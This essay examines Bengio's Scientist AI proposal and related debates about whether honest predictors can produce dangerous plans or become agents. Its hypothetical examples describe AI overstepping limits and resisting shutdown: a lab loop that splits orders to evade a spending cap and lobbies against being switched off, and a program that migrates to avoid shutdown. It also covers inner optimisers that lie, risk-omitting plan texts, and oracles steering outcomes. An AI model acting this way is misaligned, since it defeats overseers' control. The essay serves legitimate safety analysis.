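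Bensinger's reply applies to imitators in general. He isn't sure systems like GPT can ever become capable enough to invent brain emulation. If they can, he expects most ways of imitating people that well to look like an alien process skilled at imitation, because a system doesn't have to be human to model humans, just as it doesn't have to be a cloud to model clouds.

For an ordinary request, Pope's side seems stronger. A model that has learned from decades of grant proposals and clinical guidelines will mostly suggest trials, screening and drug development, because that is what people write when they plan cancer research. It is much closer to the forecast of what people would try than to Bensinger's formal language. But this is less reassuring because people now write a great deal about using AI to cure cancer, so that is becoming a familiar plan too. Familiar plans also help less the more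 a user insists on succeeding at something people have never managed, since most of those plans have already failed.

One commenter raised a more practical objection, that people have carried out many plans and none has killed everyone. When scientists built the atomic bomb, they checked that it wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. The commenter didn't expect people working with slightly superhuman AIs, under the normal reviews of science, to be much more dangerous than science already is. In the commenter's view, the danger would come from an automated laboratory that planned and carried out its research with nobody checking.

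This is a good argument against the button in Bensinger's story, and an answer-only system makes such reviews possible. The argument is less convincing for plans that reviewers can't understand. The physicists could check their bomb because they understood the physics. Past success in reviewing human plans doesn't show that reviewers would catch a dangerous step in a plan that no person could have written.

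### Adding conditions to the request

A user can ask for a specific kind of plan rather than any plan that works. One commenter suggested asking a predictor how a human would achieve the goal and then following the predicted plan. The plans a human would use are very different from the full set of plans that would work, so Bensinger would need a separate argument that they are dangerous.

The suggestion helps, but it gives up some of the power that made the system attractive. In the three-route example, the most likely human plan is to continue existing trials, which has a 5% chance of finding a cure. If the user instead asks for a human plan that succeeds, the plan to build an agent returns, at 45%, because people would build the agent.

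The user could also rule out agents explicitly. The best remaining route is then the human-led programme, and the chance of a cure falls from 0.5 to 0.10. Many people would accept that reduction for the sake of safety, but a patient with a year to live might not. The user could instead limit the resources a plan may use. A commenter who thought Bensinger's worry was overblown noted that human goals normally come with a budget, and that designers could teach an AI to treat goals in the same way. If the request were "Find the best use of $500 million over five years", seizing a power station would not count in a plan's favour.

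How well such conditions work depends on their wording. A plan that avoids the word "agent" might still call for "an automated system that selects and runs experiments until a cure is found", which would meet the definition of an agent used here. A stricter rule may also exclude ordinary laboratory software.

The plan might call for a modest agent, such as one that proposes molecules for a chemist to approve. A good plan could well include the chemist because supervision is useful, since an unsupervised agent that wastes a year's laboratory budget also lowers the chance of a cure. But supervision slows the work down, and at some point a more independent agent may be more likely to find a cure. A planner that judges plans only by the chance of a cure would then drop the chemist.

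Bensinger thinks a safe system would need machinery that selects from a much narrower range of plans, ones that are powerful enough for the task but far less dangerous than most plans that would work. He adds that training can produce a system that only appears to have this machinery, because it behaves well in the situations it was trained on. Novel science would take it outside those situations almost by definition.

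### What Bengio and colleagues concede about plans

Bengio and colleagues, who proposed Scientist AI, accept part of this criticism. But their 2025 paper gives three reasons why the system would differ from an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by collecting rewards. The system keeps many hypotheses about the world instead of learning one policy for getting rewards. It carries no memory from one query to the next. It also answers questions of every kind, including many unrelated to finding actions to reach a goal.

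A request for an action plan removes the last of these differences, at least for that query. The paper concedes that instrumental goals could then return, partly because sampling plans that are likely to succeed might mimic maximising a reward.

An honest predictor that never received a reward can give exactly the same answers as a system trained to earn one. Suppose a system gets a reward of log P(C | a, x) for proposing plan a, so that plans more likely to work earn more. It is also penalized for departing from what people usually try, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its best strategy is to propose each plan with a probability proportional to P(a | x) × P(C | a, x). This is the same as sampling from the plans that end in a cure, which is what the honest predictor does.

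The penalty keeps the sample close to familiar plans, but an ordinary request for a dependable plan can easily weaken it without anyone noticing. Reliability matters in medicine, so a user might ask for a plan that would work in each of two independent attempts. The chance of success then counts twice, and the agent's share in the three-route example rises from 45% to 85%. If the user asks for three successes out of three, the share is 97%, and the sampler is very nearly a maximiser.

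Designers could cause the same shift in the software. The 2025 paper proposes sampling with a GFlowNet, a neural network trained to draw options in proportion to a score. Elsewhere, the paper notes that changing the temperature, which controls how strongly the network favours high scores, can help turn the network into an approximate optimiser.

The other worry in the paper is about goals that are hard to reach within the safety rules. Suppose one candidate plan in ten would work but is unsafe, and the rules wrongly let through 1% of these. If another one in ten would work safely, only about 1% of the working plans that get past the rules are unsafe. If just one in 10,000 would work safely, the unsafe share is about 91%. The rules are equally good in both cases, but the harder goal has so few safe solutions that the unsafe plans let through outnumber them.

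The paper's remedy is to ask about a world that the system's output cannot influence. This doesn't keep the agent out of the plan, because if building an agent is the best way to cure cancer, it is still the best way in a world where nobody sees the answer.

### Counting what plans contain

Neither Bensinger's essay nor the discussion under it includes measurements of the plans that AI systems write. Bengio and colleagues cite controlled tests in which AI systems given one goal also pursued instrumental goals. Those tests are evidence about what a system does to complete its own task, which may differ from what it would advise a hospital to do.

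Researchers could test the claim about plans more directly by asking several models and human experts for plans to achieve medical goals of increasing difficulty, from a better screening programme to a cure for all cancers. Readers who didn't know the source of each plan would count the steps that build an autonomous AI, or that gather more money and authority than the task needs. The researchers could then repeat the test with the best of 50 plans instead of the first one, and with requests that rule out agents.

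If Bensinger's argument is right, dangerous steps should become more common as goals get harder and selection gets stricter, but if Pope is right about human data, plans should stay fairly close to those of experts. Testing these predictions would be useful, but nobody can yet check which plans would cure cancer. Readers would have to choose the plans that seemed most likely to work, and a plan can seem likely to work because it sounds like proposals they already know.

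## Training a predictor to have no stake in its answers

Readers can check a cancer plan for dangerous steps only if they can trust the system's estimates of what those steps would do. A predictor with the goal of getting people to build a particular agent could include it in the plan and then report a low chance of harm. Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to prevent this by training the predictor in a way that gives it no goals.

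In 2026, Bengio and colleagues traced the hidden goals of current AI systems to two stages of training. Language models first learn to imitate text written by people who had goals of their own, including staying alive. Developers then reward the models for answers that human raters like, which amounts to rewarding them for their effects on people. Bengio and colleagues call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified and that may not show in the answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, gives flattery as a mild example and resistance to shutdown as a severe one.

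Bengio told 80,000 Hours that honest AI requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. It also means training a new model from scratch, because a model that has already learned to imitate people could carry human-like agency into the new system. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to fine-tune existing language models only as a short-term measure, to get a usable guardrail sooner.

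### Rewriting text as "someone claimed X"

Before training, a program turns every source into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proved statement. A communication act records that a named person or organisation said something, with the source and date.

If a company announces, "Our drug shrinks tumours," the training data would contain "The company announced in March 2027 that its drug shrinks tumours", which is true whether or not the drug works. Most ordinary sources are recorded this way by default, as communication acts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of turning even a greeting, "Hello!", into a true statement, "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" A scanner's reading of a tumour's width, by contrast, could be entered directly as a fact.

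This matters for goals as well as for accuracy. If a novel contains a robot that begs not to be switched off, the record shows only that a novelist wrote those words. Training rewards the predictor for explaining the passage, whereas it rewards an ordinary language model for continuing the passage in the robot's voice. The predictor could still imitate the robot, but the authors claim that it would no longer answer questions about the world by imitation.

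If the program wrongly labels "this drug is safe" as a fact, the predictor will treat it as certain, and later evidence can't lower its probability. The proposed safeguards are checks that flag suspicious records, and more cautious answers where the labelling is in doubt.

### The truth of X as a hidden variable

A predictor trained only on records of what people said could become very good at predicting what people say. To get at the facts, the design treats the truth of each claim as a hidden variable, which nobody observes directly but which helps explain the records. Whenever a record states that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. It can add others, such as that the speaker wanted to sell something.

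Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one cancer drug in ten works. The company selling a drug would announce success 90% of the time if the drug worked and 60% if it didn't. After the announcement, the chance that the drug works is 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 14%. A separate laboratory would report success 90% of the time if the drug worked and 5% if it didn't. If the laboratory also reports success, and its errors are independent of the company's, the chance rises to 75%.

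The predictor isn't given these reliabilities, so it has to infer them from how claims, measurements and later results fit together. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn real facts because one fact can explain many reports by different authors and in different languages. They call this an assumption that builders should test, for example by checking whether the predictor gives the same answer when someone paraphrases or translates a question.

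The assumption looks weakest where there is a lot of talk and little measurement. If all the speakers share a mistake, "X is true" and "everyone believes X" explain the records about equally well. Whether a new kind of research agent would be safe may be such a question, because people have written many opinions about such agents but have had few chances to observe one.

### Approximating the posterior

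Training adjusts the predictor Q to reduce an objective J, which measures how far Q's answers are from the posterior Pₙ. J is zero only if Q gives the same probability as the posterior for every question. Such answers can still be wrong, but they are called honest because they depend on the starting beliefs, the data and the range of theories considered, and never on how useful an answer would be to anyone.

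Each question should have only one best answer. If several answers scored equally well, a hidden preference could decide between them without lowering the predictor's score. The 2025 paper points out that this can happen when a question has an impossible condition. A conditional probability is a ratio, and an impossible condition makes it zero divided by zero, so any number is an acceptable answer to "If this drug cures every patient and also cures nobody, will hospitals buy it?" The paper proposes excluding inconsistent questions, which is easy in this case but could be hard for a 200-page plan in which two contradictory statements are many pages apart.

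They also argue that Scientist AI becomes safer and more accurate with more computing power, since extra computation brings the network closer to the one right answer. The 2026 paper proves that confident errors become rare as training continues, but the proof assumes that the network converges on the posterior for the questions people will ask. In practice, the network could miss good theories. The authors compare the search to a visually impaired person trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. If the network misses the theory in which a treatment is dangerous, its estimate of harm will be too low.

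Researchers have used GFlowNets, which sample options in proportion to a score, to approximate posteriors over causal models. By early 2025 they had done so only for short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

### No memory between questions

The predictor keeps no record of earlier questions, so asking the same thing twice gives the same answer. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that an agent normally needs a lasting internal state to keep track of its goal and situation. Without one, a predictor has more difficulty carrying out a scheme that takes months.

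This does not remove a goal already in the network's weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one question to the next. Two copies that never communicate could push their users in the same direction because they have the same weights. A question can also bring back some of the missing history. In the 2026 safety analysis, the information available for estimating harm may include a list of earlier questions.

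A hidden agent might also work out its situation from clues in the question. The 2025 paper proposed preventing this by leaving the AI out of the question or stipulating that the AI has no effect on the world. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that making an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself is philosophically difficult. This objection applies less to the 2026 design, which requires the predictor to estimate the effects of releasing its own answers.

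### No reward for consequences

Consequence invariance requires that nothing in a training run favour a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of its answers. This applies to the objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. AI companies usually improve their models by watching how people respond to them, which this requirement rules out within a training run.

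Suppose two saved versions of a predictor fit the training data equally well. Hospitals try both, and more patients survive where doctors use version B. If the developers chose B for that reason, they would break the rule against selecting a predictor for its effects on the world, even though they meant well. They could still record the hospital results and use them as data in a later training run.

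The predictor can learn about consequences under this rule, including the harm its own answers might do. Training penalises it for a wrong estimate of harm but never for the harm itself. However, the rule doesn't obviously prevent slower selection outside training. If a company trains a new predictor every year and keeps only the designs that customers renew, the customers are selecting for the effects of the predictors' answers, even if each training run follows the rule.

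Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Let σ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the starting probabilities. For a predictor Q, let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled question. The objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ. If J scored predictors better for making a fair coin land heads, swapping heads and tails would change the score, and J would fail the test. The posterior passes the corresponding test for predictors.

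In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the system's announced prediction affects which way it goes. If the system announces a chance of a move right between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. The prediction is self-fulfilling, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which chance the system announces. A predictor with a goal could use this freedom to steer the marker to position 5, by pushing it right whenever it is below 5 and left whenever it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because it has to push left at 3 as hard as it pushes right at −3, and steering to 5 requires pushing right at both. It could still steer to 0, because the pushes toward 0 from either side can mirror each other.

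According to the paper, the strength of this protection depends on how many such symmetries people can express in questions, which it doesn't analyse. The requirement applies to the training process, not to every predictor along the way, because a half-trained network makes lopsided errors and would almost certainly fail it. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to certify from the outside that a training process meets the mathematical definition.

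### The safety theorem

Networks start from random settings and are trained on data in random order, so two runs of the same training program produce different predictors. The main theorem of the 2026 paper gives an upper limit on the probability that a run produces a dangerous one.

The designers choose a harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A predictor counts as dangerous if letting people use it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that refuses every question. The log-odds of an event with probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If H has a 1 in 10,000 chance when the system refuses every question, and A_safe is 0.69, the predictor can roughly double that chance before it counts as dangerous.

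The authors then sort all possible predictors into bands by their value of J, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. The theorem uses two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random.
- C_bad is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

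At every step of training, the theorem gives

Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

In each band, the dangerous share during training is at most C_bad times its initial value, and therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

As an invented example, suppose that in the worst band one random predictor in a trillion is dangerous (R_shell = 10⁻¹²), and training makes dangerous predictors up to a thousand times as common (C_bad = 10³). Then at most one training run in a billion (10⁻⁹) produces a dangerous predictor. According to the paper, neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice, so the case for safety depends on the reasons given for expecting both to be small.

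### How the bound could fail

The main reason to expect a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation is only meant to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent.

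A real network's errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same weights produce every answer. A predictor that had learned to underrate slow psychological harm could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one predictor in 100,000 in some band were dangerous because of this flaw, R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁵. A thousandfold enrichment would raise the bound to at least 1%.

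If a government is ready to build whatever agent the system recommends for curing cancer, one falsely low estimate of harm could be enough to cause that harm. The argument covers only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, and that require either many departures from the posterior or very large ones. If one predictor in 100 makes the single error that matters, a thousandfold enrichment gives a bound of 10, which is useless because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

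An appendix to the paper replaces the assumption of independent errors with a geometric argument. We can picture a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. If the arrows in a band point in random directions, hardly any of them will point mainly towards harm. For example, if there are a million dimensions and 10,000 of them matter for harm, an arrow has on average 1% of its squared length in those 10,000. By the paper's formula, the chance that an arrow's share reaches 2% is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

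This is an enormous safety margin, but it depends on the arrows being close to random. The authors acknowledge that it could collapse if harmful errors line up with directions that J barely penalises and that many networks share. It also isn't enough for almost all random networks to produce harmless noise, because R_shell is the share in the worst band, and the bands include the rare random networks that happen to predict as well as a trained one. The dispute is about whether networks that capable tend to contain goals.

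C_bad could be large if a trait that training favours happens to correlate with danger. Suppose that, among equally accurate predictors, those with an internal planner are easier for the training algorithm to reach. Training would then find planners more often even though nobody rewarded planning. If R_shell is 10⁻¹² and C_bad is 10¹⁰, the bound is 1%, but if C_bad is 10¹², the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. Consequence invariance removes any deliberate push towards dangerous predictors, but it can't exclude an accidental one. The theorem therefore takes limited enrichment as an assumption, supported by informal arguments.

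One proposed test is to compare predictors with similar loss and see whether anything visible to the training algorithm, such as gradient size, predicts which ones are dangerous. Researchers could also search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Finding none would prove little, because if the true share were 10⁻¹², researchers would have to examine about a trillion predictors to expect to find one.

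For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper offers a simpler result. As training brings the predictor closer to the posterior, the risk from using the predictor approaches the risk from using the posterior. This result doesn't require a claim about enrichment, but it assumes guardrail adequacy, meaning that perfectly honest answers stay within the allowed risk once the guardrail has checked them.

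The main theorem also needs that assumption to give a small number. If the posterior is dangerous, most predictors very close to it will probably be dangerous too. R_shell will then be close to 1, and further training will move the predictor towards the danger. The claim that more computing power makes the system safer would then be false, although the system would still become more honest.

### Ten extra bits

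The 2025 paper has a different argument against hidden goals, in reply to a concern that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised in 2016. Some of the many theories of the world in the posterior might explain the data well but also include a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues answer that the agenda would make the theory longer. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable, and an elaborate agenda would need many more. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the network needs for its predictions, making some of them less accurate. The researchers say that more research is needed to understand this threat.

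The factor of 1,024 compares one theory with one alternative that is ten bits longer. There are 1,024 ways to fill in those ten bits, so all the longer theories together could have as much weight as the original. Most of them would be gibberish or harmless, but the total probability of a hidden agenda depends on how many agendas there are as well as on their length. Better predictions can also cancel the penalty. If a longer theory makes the observed data 1,024 times as probable as the original does, the two theories end up equally probable.

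A good theory of the world also has to describe people and companies, which have goals and make plans. Since the theory already has to model planning, adding a hidden agenda that uses this model might take only a few more bits. The argument still gives a reason to prefer theories without agendas, but ten bits is not a large margin, and nobody has measured how many bits a dangerous agenda would take.

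A bigger problem is that the length penalty applies to theories in the posterior, but people will put their questions to a neural network that only approximates that posterior. Training might produce an inner optimiser, a goal-directed process that arises inside the network because it helps with the task. An inner optimiser could answer honestly during almost all of training and lie only about plans that affect its goal.

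Such a lie might barely change the training loss. If it added 10 units to the loss on a question, and only one training question in ten million prompted it, the average loss would rise by a millionth of a unit. To reduce this problem, the 2026 design reserves a minimum share of the training weight for questions about harm. How much that helps depends on whether the training questions resemble the ones that would trigger the lie.

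Bengio and colleagues (2026) recognise that a malicious process in the weights would make the network depart from the posterior, and they rely on the rarity argument to argue that this is improbable. The length penalty therefore supports only the claim that the posterior is an honest target. Whether training gets close enough to that target without producing a dishonest network depends on C_bad and R_shell.

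### Knowledge the predictor doesn't report

A network may contain information that never reaches its answers. For example, its weights might encode strong evidence that a proposed agent will escape, while it answers that the agent probably won't. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report the information it contains instead of what a person would say.

Scientist AI partly addresses this by putting its reasoning into sentences. The final answer depends on the probabilities the predictor gives to the Explainer's statements. If an explanation sounds plausible but doesn't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, which J penalises. A lie would therefore have to stay consistent across a chain of statements that people can read.

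The design also allows the predictor to answer directly, without the Explainer, but that protection is then weaker. The authors acknowledge that ELK "is not fully resolved", because the network could hold beliefs that no sentence captures. They think a full solution is unnecessary because such beliefs could cause serious harm only through coordinated errors, which the theorem is supposed to make rare.

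Bengio (2025) takes the same position in a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. According to the talk's summary, the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and people can trust it when it expresses high confidence. For a question about harm, withholding knowledge is acceptable only if the guardrail treats an uncertain answer as a reason to stop.

### Reactions and evidence so far

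The 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained Scientist AI. On November 10, 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system. Funding is less of an obstacle now. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments are providing C$300 million, partly for the computing power LawZero needs to work at scale.

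The paper suggests testing the method without a full system. Researchers could fine-tune an existing language model with the new objective and rewritten data, then see whether it became safer and reasoned more accurately. A good result would be evidence for the method, but it wouldn't show that R_shell is tiny, and the model might keep drives from its earlier training.

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours before the paper came out, mentions critics who think the approach would be less technically solid in practice. They also worry that it could arrive too late to matter because the leading models are advancing so fast. *AI Safety* (2026), a response published after the paper, treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system, alongside independent verification and operational controls. That seems right, given how much the theorem assumes about the guardrail and the people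 around the predictor.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, because the theorem measures harm by the posterior's own estimates. If the training data contain no case of a research agent escaping from its laboratory, an honest predictor might put the chance of disaster at 1% when the true figure is 30%. This predictor can still count as safe under the theorem, because the posterior contains the same error.

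The guarantee also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, tampering with the training data to produce a harmful posterior, or interactions between several predictors. A predictor with no goals would be as accurate for someone designing a biological weapon as for a doctor, and the 2025 paper lists weapons and mass propaganda among the possible abuses.

The 2026 theorem also doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, since it addresses only danger from the predictor itself. Wiblin reports that Bengio had already extended the design by the time of their interview and believed the honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but that would need its own proof.

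The theorem limits the chance of a dangerous departure from honest answers, not the chance that an honestly described plan goes wrong. Suppose the predictor correctly reports that building a research agent has a 50% chance of curing cancer and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the guardrail lets the answer through and a health ministry builds the agent, the ministry takes on the 5% risk. Lowering C_bad × R_shell from one in a billion to zero would not reduce that risk.

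## How acting on answers can bring agency back

A predictor with no goals can change the world only through the people and programs that use its answers. A health ministry might follow a plan. A laboratory's software might carry out one answer after another. Investors might make a forecast come true by reacting to it. None of this requires the predictor to have a goal or make a mistake, although either would make matters worse.

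### Does following an oracle make it an agent?

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper claimed that an oracle becomes an agent once someone acts on its advice. The user mattmacdermott replied that an agent's outputs are selected to cause outcomes, while an oracle's depend on something like truth. He is evidently Matt MacDermott, who co-wrote the paper with Bengio and colleagues, though he said in the thread that its arguments represented Bengio's views rather than his own.

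His reply suggests testing whether the output changes with what the listener will do. An agent that wants a research agent built would openly recommend building one to an eager health minister, but disguise that step in its advice to a wary one. An oracle that puts the plan's chance of success at 0.5 would give both ministers the same number.

Another participant said people will want to use an oracle more directly, by asking it what code to put in a robot and installing whatever it returns. The participant asked whether an oracle trained only on truth could still push the world towards a particular result when people use it this way.

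It could. Suppose a laboratory wants its robot to screen 10,000 compounds by the end of the year and asks which of two programs is more likely to manage it. Program A only does the screening. Program B also moves its work to another computer whenever staff try to switch it off. The numbers here are invented:

| | Program A finishes | Program B finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leave the robot alone | 90% | 85% |
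| Staff switch it off at the first sign of trouble | 20% | 80% |

An honest oracle will recommend A to the laboratory that leaves its robot alone and B to the one that interferes, because whether a program will finish depends partly on what the staff do. The reply treats an answer that changes with people's future behaviour as the mark of a worrying agent, but this answer changes only because the truth does. The oracle has no preference for finished screenings. If someone asks which program is easier to switch off, it will say A in both laboratories. The push towards finishing comes from the question, and the robot acts on the answer.

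The reply is still right about something important. If the staff read program B, dislike it and delete it, the oracle won't offer them a disguised version. An honest answer can include ways around people who oppose the plan, but it wasn't selected for getting past people who might reject the answer itself.

A small change in what the system computes can remove that protection. Scoring a plan means estimating the chance of a cure if someone carries it out. A designer might instead score each possible text by the chance of a cure if the user reads it, which also depends on whether the user will go along with the plan. Suppose the plan to build an agent has a 50% chance of working and there is no other route to a cure. If 20% of ministers would accept the plan after reading a full account of its risks, that text scores 0.10. A text that leaves out the risks, and that 80% would accept, scores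 0.40, so the system chooses it. All the probabilities are correct, and the misleading text may contain no false sentences.

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the extreme case, an AI that chooses its text to maximise expected utility. Restricting such an AI to text doesn't stop it being an agent. It acts by writing, as a person acts by moving muscles, and its readers are part of the environment it is trying to optimise. Treating its output as suggestions interrupts the loop between the AI and the world but doesn't change the AI's design. Unlike the honest oracle with the robot code, this kind of answerer is flawed from the start.

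A critic in the LessWrong thread made the more practical point that people can easily build some kind of agent by accident, so choosing not to build one may be difficult. In the critic's view, all it takes is a consistent causal process leading from the oracle's outputs to the world, even with no feedback. A hospital that always buys whichever drug the system ranks first has set up such a process, probably without anyone there thinking about agents.

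MacDermott thought the risk of a dangerous agent depended heavily on how developers trained the system. In his view, such an agent becomes more likely the more the training depends on outcomes, the longer the period over which developers measure them, and the tighter the feedback between the system and the world. It also matters how much of the world lies between the model and the outcome. He put a system trained on a company's share price, acting and observing many times a second for years, at one extreme and a predictor scored only on its outputs at the other. He accepted that an agent might still emerge by accident from such a predictor but thought it much less likely.

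This seems a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals in a predictor. It is weaker evidence about the finished product, because a user can add long horizons and tight feedback after training.

### Building an agent out of questions

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that bad actors might turn Scientist AI into an agent by using a program to ask it repeatedly what to do next. They mention military and economic purposes, and give a dangerous new weapon as an example of a goal.

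A cancer laboratory could write the same program with the best of intentions:

1. Store a goal in a text file, such as "Find a compound that shrinks this tumour in mice by December."
2. Start an empty log.
3. List some possible actions, send the predictor the goal and the log, and ask which action a highly capable agent would take next.
4. Carry out the most probable one, using the laboratory's ordering system, robots and email.
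5. Add the result to the log and go back to step 3.

The first few passes might go like this:

| Pass | Latest entry in the log | Most probable next action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Order 200 compounds that resemble known drugs |
| 2 | The ordering system rejected the purchase for exceeding the $5,000 limit | Split the purchase into several smaller ones |
| 3 | The compounds arrived, and 12 of them slowed tumour cells in a dish | Test those 12 in mice |
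| 4 | The manager plans to switch the program off on Friday to save money | Email the manager the best results and ask for another month |

The goal comes from the text file, the memory from the log, which puts the whole history into each new question, and the ability to act from the code that places orders and sends email. The predictor supplies the knowledge of what a capable agent would do, and the program turns that into a decision by picking the most probable action.

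Together, the parts select actions that bring about a result, as an agent does, even though no single part is an agent. The text file and the log do nothing, the ordering code can't choose what to order, and the predictor has no goal of finding a compound.

By the fourth pass the program has got around a spending limit and argued against its own shutdown. Both actions came from the predictor's answers about capable agents, which often do these things, and not from any goal of its own. The critic in the thread made the related point that any system trained to predict agents over long periods will learn how agents achieve their goals. This is in a sense the premise of offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns to act only from records of past behaviour.

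The wording of the question therefore matters a lot. If the program asked what a cautious technician would do, it would probably request a higher spending limit on the second pass, then save its files and shut down on the fourth. It might also find fewer compounds, so a laboratory racing a competitor would be tempted to change the wording back, which would mean editing only a few words.

Even if the predicted agent usually behaves well, a bad step becomes likely over many passes. If each pass has a 1% chance of producing a step that evades someone's control, 200 passes have an 87% chance of producing at least one such step.

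Feedback also makes the loop much more effective than a plan written in advance. If each step of a ten-step project works 80% of the time, a plan that allows one attempt at each step succeeds about 11% of the time. A loop that detects failures and allows up to three independent attempts at each step succeeds about 92% of the time. This fits MacDermott's view that a loop is much more worrying than a single written plan.

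Following a plan can turn into a loop, though. If a ministry gets stuck and returns to the system for advice, it is running the loop by hand. This is slow, and officials can refuse at every pass. A ministry that asks once a week completes about 50 passes a year, while software that asks once a minute completes more than 500,000.

Participants in the thread disagreed about where the agency lies. One thought that whether a model is an agent depends only on its training, not on how people use it. Another answered that scaffolding matters too, and that sufficiently advanced prompts might. Someone else compared the situation to the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book without understanding the language. Some philosophers reply that the room as a whole understands Chinese even though the person doesn't.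 Similarly, a model and a way of using it might together form an agent even if neither is one alone.

The comparison fits the cancer program well, and it implies that better training can't solve the problem, because a perfect predictor would make the loop more capable. A flawed predictor could add hidden aims, but the problem exists even without them.

Any protection has to come from outside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues propose technical guardrails derived from Scientist AI, security around its use, and laws. Security could keep out someone who wants to build a weapon. It would do less to protect against the cancer laboratory, an authorised user with an admirable goal and a five-step program.

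### Predictions that make themselves true

MacDermott set aside self-fulfilling predictions in a footnote to the reply about oracles. If the answer given determines what is true, truth can't be the basis for choosing that answer.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. Whether it predicts a rise or a fall, its forecast comes true because people buy or sell in response and move prices in the predicted direction.

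The same thing could happen to cancer research. Suppose funders will back a programme only if the oracle gives it at least a 50% chance of success. With their money the programme has a 60% chance, and without it 5%. If the oracle announces a chance q, the actual chance f(q) is

f(q) = 0.6 if q ≥ 0.5, and f(q) = 0.05 if q < 0.5.

An announcement q is consistent if f(q) = q, which holds only for 0.6 and 0.05. Announcing 0.3 would be a mistake, because the funders would leave and the chance would fall to 0.05. Announcing 0.6 or 0.05 would be honest, but announcing 0.05 would end the programme.

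Facts about cancer can't settle which of the two answers the oracle should give. More data might make the 60%, the 5% and the funders' threshold more certain, but there would still be two answers, even if the oracle predicted perfectly.

In practice, the programme's future might depend on the software's starting guess, an arbitrary number nobody thought about. One natural way to find a consistent answer is to start with a guess, work out the chance that would follow from announcing it, and repeat with that number until it stops changing. Starting from 0.4 gives 0.05, but starting from 0.55 gives 0.6.

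If developers reward the oracle for accuracy, the reward can determine which prediction it announces. When an event has probability p and the oracle announces p, its average squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the funded programme and 0.0475 for the unfunded one. The oracle would score better by announcing 0.05, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes this incentive to make the world more predictable, and warns that attempts to do so can be very dangerous even if they never settle on a consistent prediction.

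A predictor with a hidden goal could choose whichever forecast served that goal. Comparing its forecasts with what happened wouldn't reveal this, because either forecast would look well calibrated. Unlike the rest of the problem, this part requires a flaw in the predictor.

In the 2012 debate over tool AI, a forum user called Viliam_Bur came up with a bleaker case, in which a patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that there is no cure, that the patient will inevitably die soon, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, and the answer counts as a complete success under the machine's rule.

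The prediction of death also came true, perhaps only because the machine made it. Suppose the patient would have accepted treatment if told "You have a 90% chance of recovering", and treatment would have given them that chance. That answer would have been just as honest, but its average squared error would have been 0.09, compared with almost zero for the prediction of death. Rewarding accuracy alone could therefore also have led to the fatal answer.

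In their reply to Karnofsky, the institute's researchers pointed out that the opposite rule fails too. A machine scored only on how good the outcome is, not on accuracy, might tell the patient something false because believing it would help. If the score were the patient's happiness, the machine could score higher by talking the patient into taking drugs. The fault in all these cases is that the rule uses predictions of the patient's reactions to choose what to say, even if those predictions are perfectly accurate.

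### Choosing between consistent answers

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues responded to this problem by separating the predictor's estimate, Q(y | x), from the number the system releases, which they write as Q̃(y | x). They treat the release as an intervention. The predictor has to answer questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

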